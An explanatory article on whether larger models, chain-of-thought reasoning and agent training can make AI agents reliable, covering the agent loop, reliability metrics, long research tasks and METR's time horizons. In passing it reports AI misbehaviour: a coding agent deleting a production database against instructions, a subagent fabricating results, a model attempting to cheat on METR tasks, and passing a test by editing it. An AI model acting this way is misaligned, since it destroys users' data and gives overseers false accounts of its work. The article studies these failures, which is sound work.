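# Can larger language models with chain-of-thought reasoning and agent training become reliable agents?

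## How today's agents are built, and what is in dispute

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing actions and receiving their results until a task is done. Before it acts or answers, the model writes its reasoning as text, called a chain of thought. Software around the model, called a scaffold or harness, gives it tools, memory, checks and instructions. Developers also train the model by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat what it did in successful attempts.

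Larger models, longer reasoning and more agent training have made agents more capable, but whether they will also make agents reliable is in dispute. A reliable agent succeeds consistently, keeps succeeding when conditions change, fails in predictable ways and does limited damage when it fails. One side expects the same methods to make agents reliable. The other argues that some failures come from the network's structure or the way it learns, and that extending these methods would not fix them.

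### The language model

A language model works on tokens, which are whole numbers that stand for words, parts of words or punctuation. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence, and runs the model again. The model writes everything this way, including its reasoning and its commands to tools.

The weights are the adjustable numbers in the network that determine those probabilities. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report by Xiaomi's LLM-Core team, reports 1.02 trillion weights for the larger of its two models, which uses 42 billion of them for each token. Like nearly all current language models, this one is a transformer, a design from 2017 that stacks many layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets the computation at one token draw on other tokens in the sequence, and a second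 operation then transforms the result at each token separately.

In pretraining, developers show the network a large body of text and repeatedly adjust its weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. The larger Xiaomi model was pretrained on 30 trillion tokens. The newsletter Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) describes pretraining as imitation, since the model learns to continue a text the way its human authors did. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, commonly estimated as six per active weight per token. For the larger Xiaomi model, that comes to about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations. "Scaling" usually means increasing training compute by using a larger network, more data or both.

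A model's weights normally stay fixed after training. Any other information the model uses during a task has to fit in its context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one run, counting both input and output. The Xiaomi models have a context window of about a million tokens.

### One task through the loop

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a failing test in a small shop program. The test checks that a 10% discount on a £50 order gives £45, but the program returns £49.90.

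In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes what happens next in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools (one of which runs shell commands), a note on which files and network connections the agent may use, the current folder, and finally the programmer's request. The model then generates tokens. Some are reasoning, perhaps that it should run the test and look at the error. The rest form a tool call, which is structured text that specifies a tool and what to do with it. The model cannot run anything itself, so the scaffold executes the command, appends the output to the prompt, and runs the model again on the longer text.

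With the test result, the model can now reason in its chain of thought that £49.90 is £50 minus 0.10, so the code probably subtracts the discount rate itself instead of the rate times the price. Its next three tool calls open the pricing file, correct the line, and rerun the test, which passes. The model then writes the programmer a message with no tool call in it, which ends the loop.

In the basic loop, the only stopping signal is the model's own output, so an agent that wrote "fixed" right after the edit, without rerunning the test, would have stopped in the same way. A scaffold can run its own check only if someone builds one.

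The prompt also grows with every pass, because each run of the model receives the whole history. Bolin points out that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls on one request and use up the context window. Once the history passes a certain length, Codex therefore compacts it, replacing it with a shorter version. The model loses any detail the shorter version omits, unless the agent looks it up again.

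Developers had already trained the model with reinforcement learning. They had it attempt many tasks of this sort, used a program to run the tests, and adjusted the weights to make the choices in successful attempts more probable. A training signal that a program can compute, such as whether tests pass, is called a verifiable reward. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that in each training step its model made 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, and that attempts averaged well over 100,000 tokens. An agent that reruns the test before reporting success may do so because of its training or because of an instruction in the prompt, and a user usually cannot tell which.

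### How the recipe came together

Chain-of-thought reasoning came before agent training. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) traces the idea to "scratchpads", in which earlier researchers had models write down intermediate computations. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) then showed that a prompt alone could make models do this, if it put worked examples before the question. In one problem, a cafeteria starts with 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6, and the model has to say how many it has. The model answered 27 when the examples in its prompt gave only questions and answers, but when they included the working, it wrote out the subtraction and addition and answered 9. With eight worked examples, PaLM, Google's largest model at the time, beat the best published result on a standard set of school maths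 problems.

Two of their control experiments help explain why. When the model wrote a row of dots in place of reasoning, it did no better than with no reasoning, so the extra computation was not enough. Writing the reasoning after the answer did not help either, so the model had to write out the steps before answering. The method helped only models of roughly 100 billion weights or more, and smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical reasoning.

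*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) added actions by prompting PaLM, with its weights unchanged, to alternate between a thought, an action and the resulting observation, which is essentially the loop above. With one or two examples in the prompt, it beat systems trained on thousands of tasks by 34 percentage points on a text-based household game and by 10 on a simulated shopping site. On questions that required several Wikipedia articles, the model answered 27.4% correctly with thoughts and searches, compared with 29.4% with chain of thought alone. The researchers examined 50 failures of each method and found that invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of failures with chain of thought alone and none with searches. But reasoning errors rose from 16% of failures to 47% with searches, and the model often got stuck repeating the same thought and action.

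*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for the gains, attributing them to the close resemblance between the examples in the prompt and the task. In its experiments, small changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, disrupted performance. This is a good reason to doubt that prompting gave these models an ability to plan. It applies less to later models, whose developers trained the behaviour into the weights.

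In April 2023 two projects, AutoGPT and BabyAGI, put GPT-4 in a loop and gave it open-ended goals. The model wrote a to-do list and tried to complete the items one by one. According to Understanding AI, the model would make a small mistake early on and fail to correct it, and its work would become more confused as it went on. One reviewer complained that BabyAGI kept revising its first task and never moved on to the second. Most users had given up on both projects by the end of the year.

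The next change was mainly in training. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which had been trained through reinforcement learning to produce chains of thought hundreds or thousands of tokens long before answering. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published a method of this kind with its R1 model in January 2025. DeepSeek trained the model on maths and programming problems whose answers software could check, and its reasoning grew longer during training, although no one had set the length.

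To become agents, models also had to be trained on whole tasks instead of single answers. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) defines the difference formally. In the older kind of training, an episode consists of one prompt and one response. In agentic reinforcement learning, the model acts many times in an environment that it sees only in part and that changes as it acts, and the reward may not come until the task is over. OpenAI's o3, from 2025, combined trained reasoning with tool use. According to Brown's lecture slides, *RL for LLMs*, o1 worked for seconds, o3 worked for minutes, a later OpenAI model for mathematics competitions worked for hours, and current scaffolds keep models going for days or weeks. These running times don't measure how often the work is correct.

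By 2026 developers were preparing models for agent work well before reinforcement learning started. Xiaomi added a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning that trained the model on records of agents at work. It then spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the larger model. In *MiMo-V2.6*, the company's own measurements show that model's score on DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, rising from 58.4 to 72.6. That is a large gain for the money, but the model still fails more than a quarter of the benchmark on an average attempt.

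### Four kinds of remedy

Suppose an agent is told never to touch the customer database, but does so forty steps later. Its developers could try four fixes.

1. A larger model, with more weights and more pretraining data, in the hope that it makes better use of a long prompt.
2. Different training tasks. The network and the training procedure stay as they are, but the model now practises long jobs in which an attempt earns nothing if it breaks an early instruction.
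3. Better surrounding software. The scaffold repeats the instruction every few steps, or simply refuses any command that touches the database.
4. A new architecture or learning method, for instance a network with a permanent store for such instructions, or a procedure that changes the weights while the agent works.

Model size, chain-of-thought reasoning and agent training can substitute for one another to some extent. Yao and colleagues found that small versions of PaLM were poor at combining thoughts and actions when they were only prompted. After training on 3,000 successful examples, the 8-billion-parameter version outperformed the 62-billion-parameter version with any of the prompting methods tested. One can also depend on another. For example, chain-of-thought prompts did not help models below a certain size.

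An obstacle calls for a new architecture or learning method only if scaling up as far as anyone can afford would not reduce it enough, training cannot remove it, and software cannot compensate for it. Each of these conditions is harder to establish than it looks.

The limit on how reliable agents can become through scaling depends as much on prices and budgets as on the networks themselves. If every tenfold increase in training compute halved an agent's failure rate, going from 8% to 1% would take a thousand times the compute. The weakness would shrink with scale, but it might as well be permanent if nobody were willing to pay for that much compute.

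Whether developers could train a weakness away is even harder to settle, because a model's failure shows only that its own training did not remove the weakness. By about 2025, language models could stay on course over many steps in many programming tasks, although in 2023 agents such as BabyAGI went in circles and it was reasonable to conclude that models could not do this. Understanding AI attributes the improvement mostly to reinforcement learning, but pretraining, tools and scaffolds also improved over the same period, so the history does not isolate the cause. This improvement does not show that every weakness will be overcome.

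Software can offset an error only if something in the environment reveals it, as a failing test does. A weak legal argument produces no such signal. This also makes training harder, because a program that cannot identify a good brief cannot reward one. Tasks without a dependable check therefore weaken two of the three remedies, and they are a natural place to look for an obstacle that none of the three removes.

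People also disagree about how much weight to put on obstacles that nobody can yet name, as Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil did in *AI Timelines*, a 2023 dialogue introduced by Habryka.

### Architecture and learning method

People often conflate a model's architecture with its learning method. The architecture is the structure of the network, which determines what operations it performs, in what order, and which tokens can influence which. The learning method is how the weights change, including what signal they change in response to, by what rule, and when. The complaint that "transformers cannot learn on the job" is about the learning method. Developers could in principle keep updating a transformer's weights after release, and a network with a very different design would have the same limitation if they froze its weights.

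In Xiaomi's models, the network's structure and its learning rule changed separately. In the larger model, 60 of the 70 layers attend only to a window of 128 tokens and the other ten attend to the whole context, which saves a great deal of computation. The team used AdamW, a standard rule for updating weights, in pretraining. It then switched to a variant of Muon, another standard rule, because in early experiments AdamW lost efficiency on the very large batches that the team's reinforcement learning needed. The network kept its basic structure through the switch.

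What counts as "new" also depends on the baseline. Reinforcement learning on long chains of thought was a change of learning method compared with how models were trained in 2022, so a sceptic who said then that pretraining alone would never yield a dependable agent had a fair point. The current dispute takes today's training methods, including that reinforcement learning, as its baseline.

The transformer, meanwhile, has changed a good deal, but gradually. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) splits a 40-layer network into an encoder and a decoder of 20 layers each, and most of the encoder's layers use a compressed and selective form of attention. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses full attention in only 24 layers and a different mechanism, Kimi Delta Attention, in the other 69, according to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026). Whether such a hybrid is still a transformer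 is debatable but matters little for reliability. Because developers have already begun to change attention over the whole context, anyone who argues that transformers cannot become dependable agents has to specify which property prevents it, whether that is this form of attention, the fixed number of layers each token passes through, or the frozen weights.

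## What reliability means and how agents measure up

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability has no meaning without a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence gathered under those conditions. All three are hard to supply for an agent such as the one that fixed the shop program's discount. If it had made the test pass by editing the test, most people would call that a failure, but a program that checks only the test result would record a success. Nobody can list in advance all the code, tools and instructions the agent will meet. The evidence may also stop applying as soon as the developer changes the model, the prompt or a tool.

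*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) responds by measuring how agents behave now and leaves a formal definition for later. The Princeton group studied how aviation, nuclear power, the car industry and other safety-critical fields assess their systems, and identified four properties of a reliable agent: consistency over repeated runs, predictability, safety, and robustness to changes in wording, tools or data formats. They call an agent predictable if its stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail. Safety covers only how rarely the agent breaks its operator's rules and how little harm results when it does, and excludes deliberate attacks and what goals the agent has.

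### Consistency

Suppose two agents each complete 90% of the tasks a company gives them. The erratic agent has a 90% chance of success on every task, while the steady agent always succeeds on the same 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest. Their accuracy is identical, but the company can find out which tasks the steady agent fails and give them to a person, whereas the erratic agent may fail on any task.

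Two measures separate them. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, independently on each attempt, then over k attempts:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds

pass^k = pᵏ, the chance that every attempt succeeds

Suppose two agents both average 90% on a benchmark. The erratic agent has a 90% chance of success on each attempt at any task, while the steady agent always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails on the rest. Pass^8 is the chance that an agent succeeds on all eight attempts at a task, averaged over the benchmark's tasks. If attempts are independent, the erratic agent's pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or about 43%, while the steady agent's is still 90%.

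| | Erratic agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| pass@8 | almost 100% | 90% |
| pass^8 | 43% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |

The erratic agent scores higher on pass@8, which is the measure that matters for some users. A programmer with a good set of tests, for example, can run the agent eight times and keep an attempt that passes. Pass^k is a better measure for a company that sends customers whatever the agent produces, because the company doesn't filter out failed attempts.

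The last row of the table uses the measure that Rabanser and colleagues chose. They run each of T tasks several times and record the share of runs that succeed on task t, written p̂ₜ. Outcome consistency is then

C = (1/T) Σₜ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

A task contributes 1 if its runs all end the same way and 0 if they split evenly. An agent that failed every task every time would also score 1, so the measure means little without the agent's accuracy. Scores also tend to be too high when each task has few runs. With five runs per task, an agent that succeeded at random half the time would score 0.2 on average instead of 0, because five runs can't split evenly and sometimes agree by chance.

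*New Paper*, a post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about the first version of the study, reported lower outcome consistency, between 30% and 75%. That version's formula scored a task zero unless all its runs had the same outcome, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard. The corrected scores, which also cover newer models, run from 0.55 to 0.87.

### Robustness, predictability and safety

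Robustness is an agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its accuracy under normal conditions, with a maximum of 1. If an agent's accuracy is 80% under normal conditions and 72% after someone rewords the instructions, its robustness to rewording is 0.9. The researchers compute the same ratio for technical faults, such as a tool that times out, and for format changes, such as a database that starts returning dates in a different style.

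To measure predictability, they ask the agent after each task how confident it is, from 0 to 100, that it succeeded. An agent is calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it states 70% confidence. An agent that stated 70% after every task and was right on 70% of them would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores wouldn't help a user decide which results to check. That requires discrimination, meaning higher confidence after successes than after failures. The researchers measure discrimination by pairing each success with each failure and calculating the share of pairs in which the success had the higher confidence, so guessing gives 0.5. A third measure, the Brier score, reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0.

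To measure safety, a language model checks the record of each run for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount or a skipped identity check. Compliance is the share of tasks with no violation. The model also grades how severe the harm is, and the researchers convert the grades to 0.25, 0.5 or 1. To get the safety score, they multiply the chance of a violation by the average severity of violations and subtract the result from 1. This score can hide serious failures. An agent that did something disastrous in one task out of a hundred would score 0.99, the same as an agent that made trivial slips in four. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because good results elsewhere could mask a rare catastrophe. Replit's coding agent, for instance, deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

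### Fifteen models, two benchmarks

The latest version of the study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The researchers tested them on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps. In tau-bench, the agent deals with simulated airline customers and succeeds only if the booking database ends up in the correct state. The airline part had 50 tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24, so the study used the remaining 26.

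Every agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also ran the tasks with five rewordings of the instructions, with injected faults and with altered data formats. Where a model allowed it, they set the temperature to zero, which minimizes randomness in how the model picks each token. Repeated runs can still differ because small numerical differences arise on busy servers.

Over roughly two years of releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on tau-bench and barely on GAIA, where Princeton found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable than their predecessors. The overall gain looks small partly because of the scale. Across the leaderboard, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Even so, the most reliable model falls short of a perfect score by 0.13, less than half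 the 0.31 shortfall of the least reliable.

Calibration and rule compliance have clearly improved in newer models. Anthropic's models in particular are better calibrated, although even these remain overconfident on tau-bench. Compliance scores on the leaderboard range from 0.67 to 0.99, and each company's most capable model is also its most compliant. Wrong charges and refunds are still the most common violation.

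Agents made much less progress in telling their successes from their failures. This ability, called discrimination, improved on tau-bench, but most models started near chance there. On GAIA it stayed flat, and some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Discrimination scores on the leaderboard run from 0.54 to 0.75, and the most accurate agent has the lowest. Its Brier score is 0.81, on a scale where higher is better. By simple arithmetic, it would have scored 0.84 if it had stated 80% confidence, equal to its accuracy, on every task, so its confidence ratings did slightly worse than a constant rating that ignores differences between tasks.

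Consistency barely improved either. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. They tended to take the same kinds of actions each time but in a different order, and the amount of compute they used for the same request varied widely, especially on GAIA.

The results on robustness look better, with most models scoring close to 1 on faults and changed formats. But the fault test was mild. According to the study's pseudocode, the software injects a fault into 20% of calls, then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. Only about a tenth of the faults remain after the retries, so the agent sees an error in roughly one call in fifty. Models handled rewording less well, with scores from 0.76 to 0.96. Several lost considerable accuracy on GAIA when the instructions contained the typos and abbreviations of ordinary users, but most recent models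 did well on tau-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a misread request does less damage on tau-bench because few actions are possible, while on the open web it can send the agent on an entirely different search.

In the study, smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers' explanation is that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more from run to run. But a weak model can be consistent by always failing, and the least accurate agent on the leaderboard, at 16.7%, has an outcome consistency of 0.80. Many of the larger models were also reasoning models, which do not let users set the temperature to zero, so they ran with more randomness than the small ones. And the four most accurate agents on the leaderboard have the four highest scores for outcome consistency, from 0.81 to 0.87. The study gives good reason to doubt that size alone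 makes models more consistent, but weaker evidence that it makes them less consistent.

The paper lists further limits. Its two benchmarks cover a narrow slice of what agents do. Each agent ran in a single scaffold, and neither of the two scaffolds was a leading commercial product such as Codex or Claude Code. The safety results depend on judgements by GPT-4o, an older model. The tau-bench score is based on 26 tasks, so one task changes it by almost four points. The researchers also had to block several ways agents could find GAIA's answers, including online copies of the benchmark. The tasks were short, and the software stopped each attempt after five minutes on tau-bench and ten on GAIA.

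### Whether capability would be enough

Rabanser and colleagues argue in an appendix that reliability needs separate attention until agents are perfectly accurate, and that agents are far from this on realistic tasks. An agent that always succeeded would also be perfectly consistent and could justifiably state 100% confidence. But two agents that sometimes fail can have the same accuracy and still differ in ways that matter a great deal to a user, as the erratic and steady agents do. Rabanser and colleagues add that imperfect accuracy will remain the normal case because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve.

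Their point about equal accuracy is right, but their point about harder benchmarks is weaker. An airline's refund requests don't get harder because agents improve, so accuracy on a fixed job may rise until the remaining differences no longer matter. An agent with 80% accuracy can have an outcome consistency as low as 0.36, if it fails equally often on every task. At 95% accuracy the lowest possible score is 0.81, and at 99.9% it is above 0.99. An accuracy of 99.9% also guarantees a pass^8 of at least 99.2%. The study describes its measures as independent of accuracy, but very high accuracy ensures high outcome consistency.

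The dispute is then about how much accuracy a job needs and how hard that is to reach. In their post on the first version, Rabanser and colleagues put the requirement for unattended, high-stakes work at 99.9% to 99.999%, and they don't think agents built on language models are on course to reach it. At 10,000 tasks a day, that range means between ten failures a day and one every ten days. They expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before, though they did not measure this. If accuracy behaves the same way, an agent at 90% is two such steps from 99.9% and four from 99.999%. In the same post, they note that a straight line through their reliability scores would reach 100% in about three years. They reasonably reject that projection, but the data are not enough to tell which curve is correct.

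### Longer and more open-ended work

Tasks that last ten minutes and have a known answer leave out much of what people would like to delegate. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents something closer to a real project. They took the central questions of two machine-learning papers that had been submitted to a leading conference but were not yet public. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect that a table of data differs from what a model was built for. Each question went to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, which had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and separate credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

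The agents did all the engineering except for one bug in the scaffold, which people patched. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People also extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they could not resolve, and this did not happen. But the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected to badly chosen data and to conclusions that did not follow from the experiments.

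These failures were partly due to limited capability. The agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the original authors', but dropped them after small, inadequate tests and never went back and started again. The same weaknesses appeared in all five runs, including two pilots and a repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, so the agents seem to have been unable to do the job yet, rather than inconsistent at it.

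Other failures were directly about reliability. Both agents broke the nine-page limit, and one that had planned 42 hours of exploration settled on a method after five. Both were instructed to use a paid reviewing tool, but only one did. Kirgis and colleagues attribute this drift from plans and instructions partly to compaction, the shortening of a long history, which Codex also performs. A bug in the scaffold made the drift worse by resetting the sessions 14 times in one run and five in the other, losing some context each time. The Codex run did not have this bug but still showed most of the same problems. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, while the other agents left more than half of their budgets unspent.

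The agents also did not act on a warning. They could send drafts to a separate copy of the model acting as a referee, and in about fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, though more mildly. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Since both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether the referee could recognise a good one. But predictability alone is not enough, because someone or something has to change the approach in response to a warning.

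The researchers found no sign that the agents hid failed experiments or invented data to make their papers more attractive. In five cases a subordinate agent made up or misreported a result, but the main agent, which had instructions to check, caught it each time. However, one agent published an access key in its code repository.

The evidence has obvious weaknesses. It covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an agent had written them. The reviewers had also already answered the same question their own way. The original authors had worked for months, and nobody tested what a person could do in six days. Several of the researchers also worked on the Princeton reliability study, so the two studies are not independent. The core team acknowledges having publicly taken the position that runaway AI progress is unlikely to be imminent. The researchers also could not use Anthropic's strongest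 models. Still, the scores were low enough that a somewhat kinder reviewer would probably have rejected the papers too.

OpenAI's own measurements suggest something similar, although the company presents them as good news. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Agents' success rates on OpenAI researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

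This figure covers only successes, so it isn't a failure rate. If agents succeeded on 80% of such tasks and a person stepped in on half of those successes, the agents managed 40% without help. Their success rate without any intervention would be between 40% and 80%, because some of the interventions may have been unnecessary. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes, left out the uncertain ones, and calls its methods preliminary. Its researchers also chose what to delegate, and presumably avoided jobs they expected to go badly. A supervised agent's success rate is therefore weak evidence of how the same agent would do alone.

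Scores on office work can mislead in another way. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents that operate a desktop computer. Its 108 workflows take agents more than 250 steps on average, compared with fewer than 30 for tasks in the original OSWorld, and the median human completion time is about 1.6 hours. The benchmark gives partial credit. Programs award most of it, and a model's judgement decides about 12% of the score. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which tests a scaffold on these workflows, reports both the average credit and the share of workflows that earned full credit.

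Partial scores and completion rates can differ widely. An agent that earned 80% of the credit on every workflow would have a partial score of 80% and a completion rate of zero. One that finished 80% of the workflows perfectly and earned nothing on the rest would score 80% on both. Near misses are likely on long workflows because forgetting a single constraint is enough to lose full credit. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that the benchmark's failure analysis covers such problems: keeping track of constraints and intermediate information, dealing with state that the screen does not show, and checking the result. An employee who can see what is missing from a partly finished expense report can still use it, but it is of little use to a company that files it automatically.

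### Assisted and unattended use

How reliable an agent has to be therefore depends on what happens to its work. If a person reviews the work before it is used, an error causes harm only if the reviewer misses it. If an agent fails on 10% of tasks and the reviewer catches 95% of the failures, undetected failures remain in 0.5% of tasks. Without review, the agent would have to succeed on 99.5% of tasks to match that.

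Reviewing an agent's work often takes less time than doing the job. Suppose a task takes a person an hour and checking the agent's version takes ten minutes. If the person redoes the 10% that fail, the average is 16 minutes per task. Even an agent that failed half the time would bring the average down to 40 minutes, as long as its failures were easy to spot. This is why programmers could adopt coding assistants widely while the assistants still made frequent mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when working on its own.

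Review protects people only if it happens before an agent's action takes effect, such as before it sends an email or deletes a file. The reviewer must also be able to judge the work in a reasonable time. Checking a discount calculation takes seconds, but the experts who assessed the research papers for Kirgis and colleagues needed days, even though they had already studied the same questions for months. The amount of work to review is also a problem. According to OpenAI, by mid-August 2026 agents in its research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, so a researcher who tried to follow everything the agents did would have had little time for anything else.

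An agent that could tell its failures from its successes would reduce this burden. If an agent failed on 10% of tasks and was always less confident on those than on the rest, a company could have a person review the least confident tenth and let the rest through unchecked, with no errors among them. If the agent's confidence were no better than chance, reviewing a tenth of the work would catch only a tenth of the failures.

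## How errors accumulate over a long task

Suppose an agent has a fixed chance e of making a fatal error at each step of a task. If the task has n steps and the errors are independent, the agent succeeds with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1%, it completes 90% of ten-step tasks, 37% of hundred-step tasks and fewer than 1% of 500-step tasks. The chance of success falls towards zero as tasks get longer, however small e is.

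Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, made the best-known version of this argument, in which each step is a token. He concluded that a model writing one token at a time must eventually stray from a correct answer.

The formula is correct, but it doesn't determine how large e is. Xiaomi's larger model scores 72.6% on the software benchmark. If it needs about 100,000 tokens to attempt each task, its rate of fatal errors is about three per million tokens. Most tokens can't ruin a task, because many wordings would do equally well and the agent can correct many of its mistakes.

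### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that no error can be repaired. But in the shop example from the first section, an agent that edited the wrong line would see the test fail again and could try another line. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of going off course at each step while on course, and a 20% chance of getting back at each step while off course. Over a long task it will be on course about 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01) of the time, or 95%, so its chance of success no longer falls towards zero as the task gets longer.

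Errors still compound if they can't be undone, such as deleting a database that has no backup, or if they give no sign that anything is wrong. If the agent catches nine errors in ten immediately and never notices the tenth, e falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the agent completes 90% of hundred-step tasks but only 37% of thousand-step tasks.

An agent's success rate also depends on whether its errors are independent. Suppose an agent never errs on half of its tasks and errs in 2% of steps on the other half. Its average error rate is 1%, but it completes 57% of hundred-step tasks, compared with 37% if every step had an independent 1% chance of error. One remedy for errors is to have the model answer each step several times and take a vote, but this helps much less if the model makes the same mistake every time.

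The error rate may also change during a task. It could rise as the history grows and the scaffold starts to shorten it. In debugging, it could fall once the agent has found the cause of the bug, since that is often the hard part and the remaining work may be routine.

### METR's time horizon

Testing these premises requires success rates on tasks of many lengths. The best-known data come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at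 which the predicted success rate is 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way.

The horizon therefore measures how difficult a task an agent can do, and agents usually finish much faster than people. The professionals, whom METR compares to new hires or freelancers, had little background for each task, so someone who already knew the project would probably need less time.

METR originally found that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced its current set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. Later estimates are closer to four months. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster's post that reports both figures,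 warns against taking the 12-hour figure literally.

That warning is well founded. Even with the current tasks, the upper end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the estimate. Only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and METR used estimates for the rest. In March 2026 it also corrected a mistake in the curve fitting that had raised recent values by up to about a fifth.

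By May, the test could no longer reliably measure the leading models. METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. In June, METR (2026) began to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but found that the result depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five separate tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget.

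In November, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. But models did worse where success required judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of these useful.

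Horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. The research institute Epoch AI cites a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu that computers of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days if measured on chess.

OpenAI's figures on its own research are lower than METR's. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, says agents now complete 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that the 80% horizon on real work at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. OpenAI and METR measure different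 tasks, and OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. Still, a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks doesn't mean that an agent completes half of all 12-hour jobs.

### From a half-life to a declining hazard

An agent that can do one day's work might not be able to do two days' work. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, explains why. If the agent has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work and the same chance on Tuesday, it has only a 25% chance of completing both.

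Ord's model is the compounding argument with time in place of steps. The hazard rate is the chance that an attempt fails in the next stretch of a task, given that it has not failed yet. If the hazard rate is constant, the chance of success on a task of length t is

S(t) = 0.5^(t / T₅₀)

where T₅₀ is the 50% horizon. T₅₀ is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay, except that the clock measures how long the work would take a person. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. It makes no difference whether an hour's work counts as one task or as six ten-minute tasks.

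On METR's early data, this curve fitted roughly as well as the logistic curve, though it has one adjustable number per model instead of two. Ord compared the fits informally and called for a proper statistical test. The 50% and 80% horizons had doubled at almost the same rate, every 212 and 213 days respectively. Ord's model explained this, since halving the hazard rate doubles every horizon. It also predicted that the 80% horizon would be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. The measured ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, was 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

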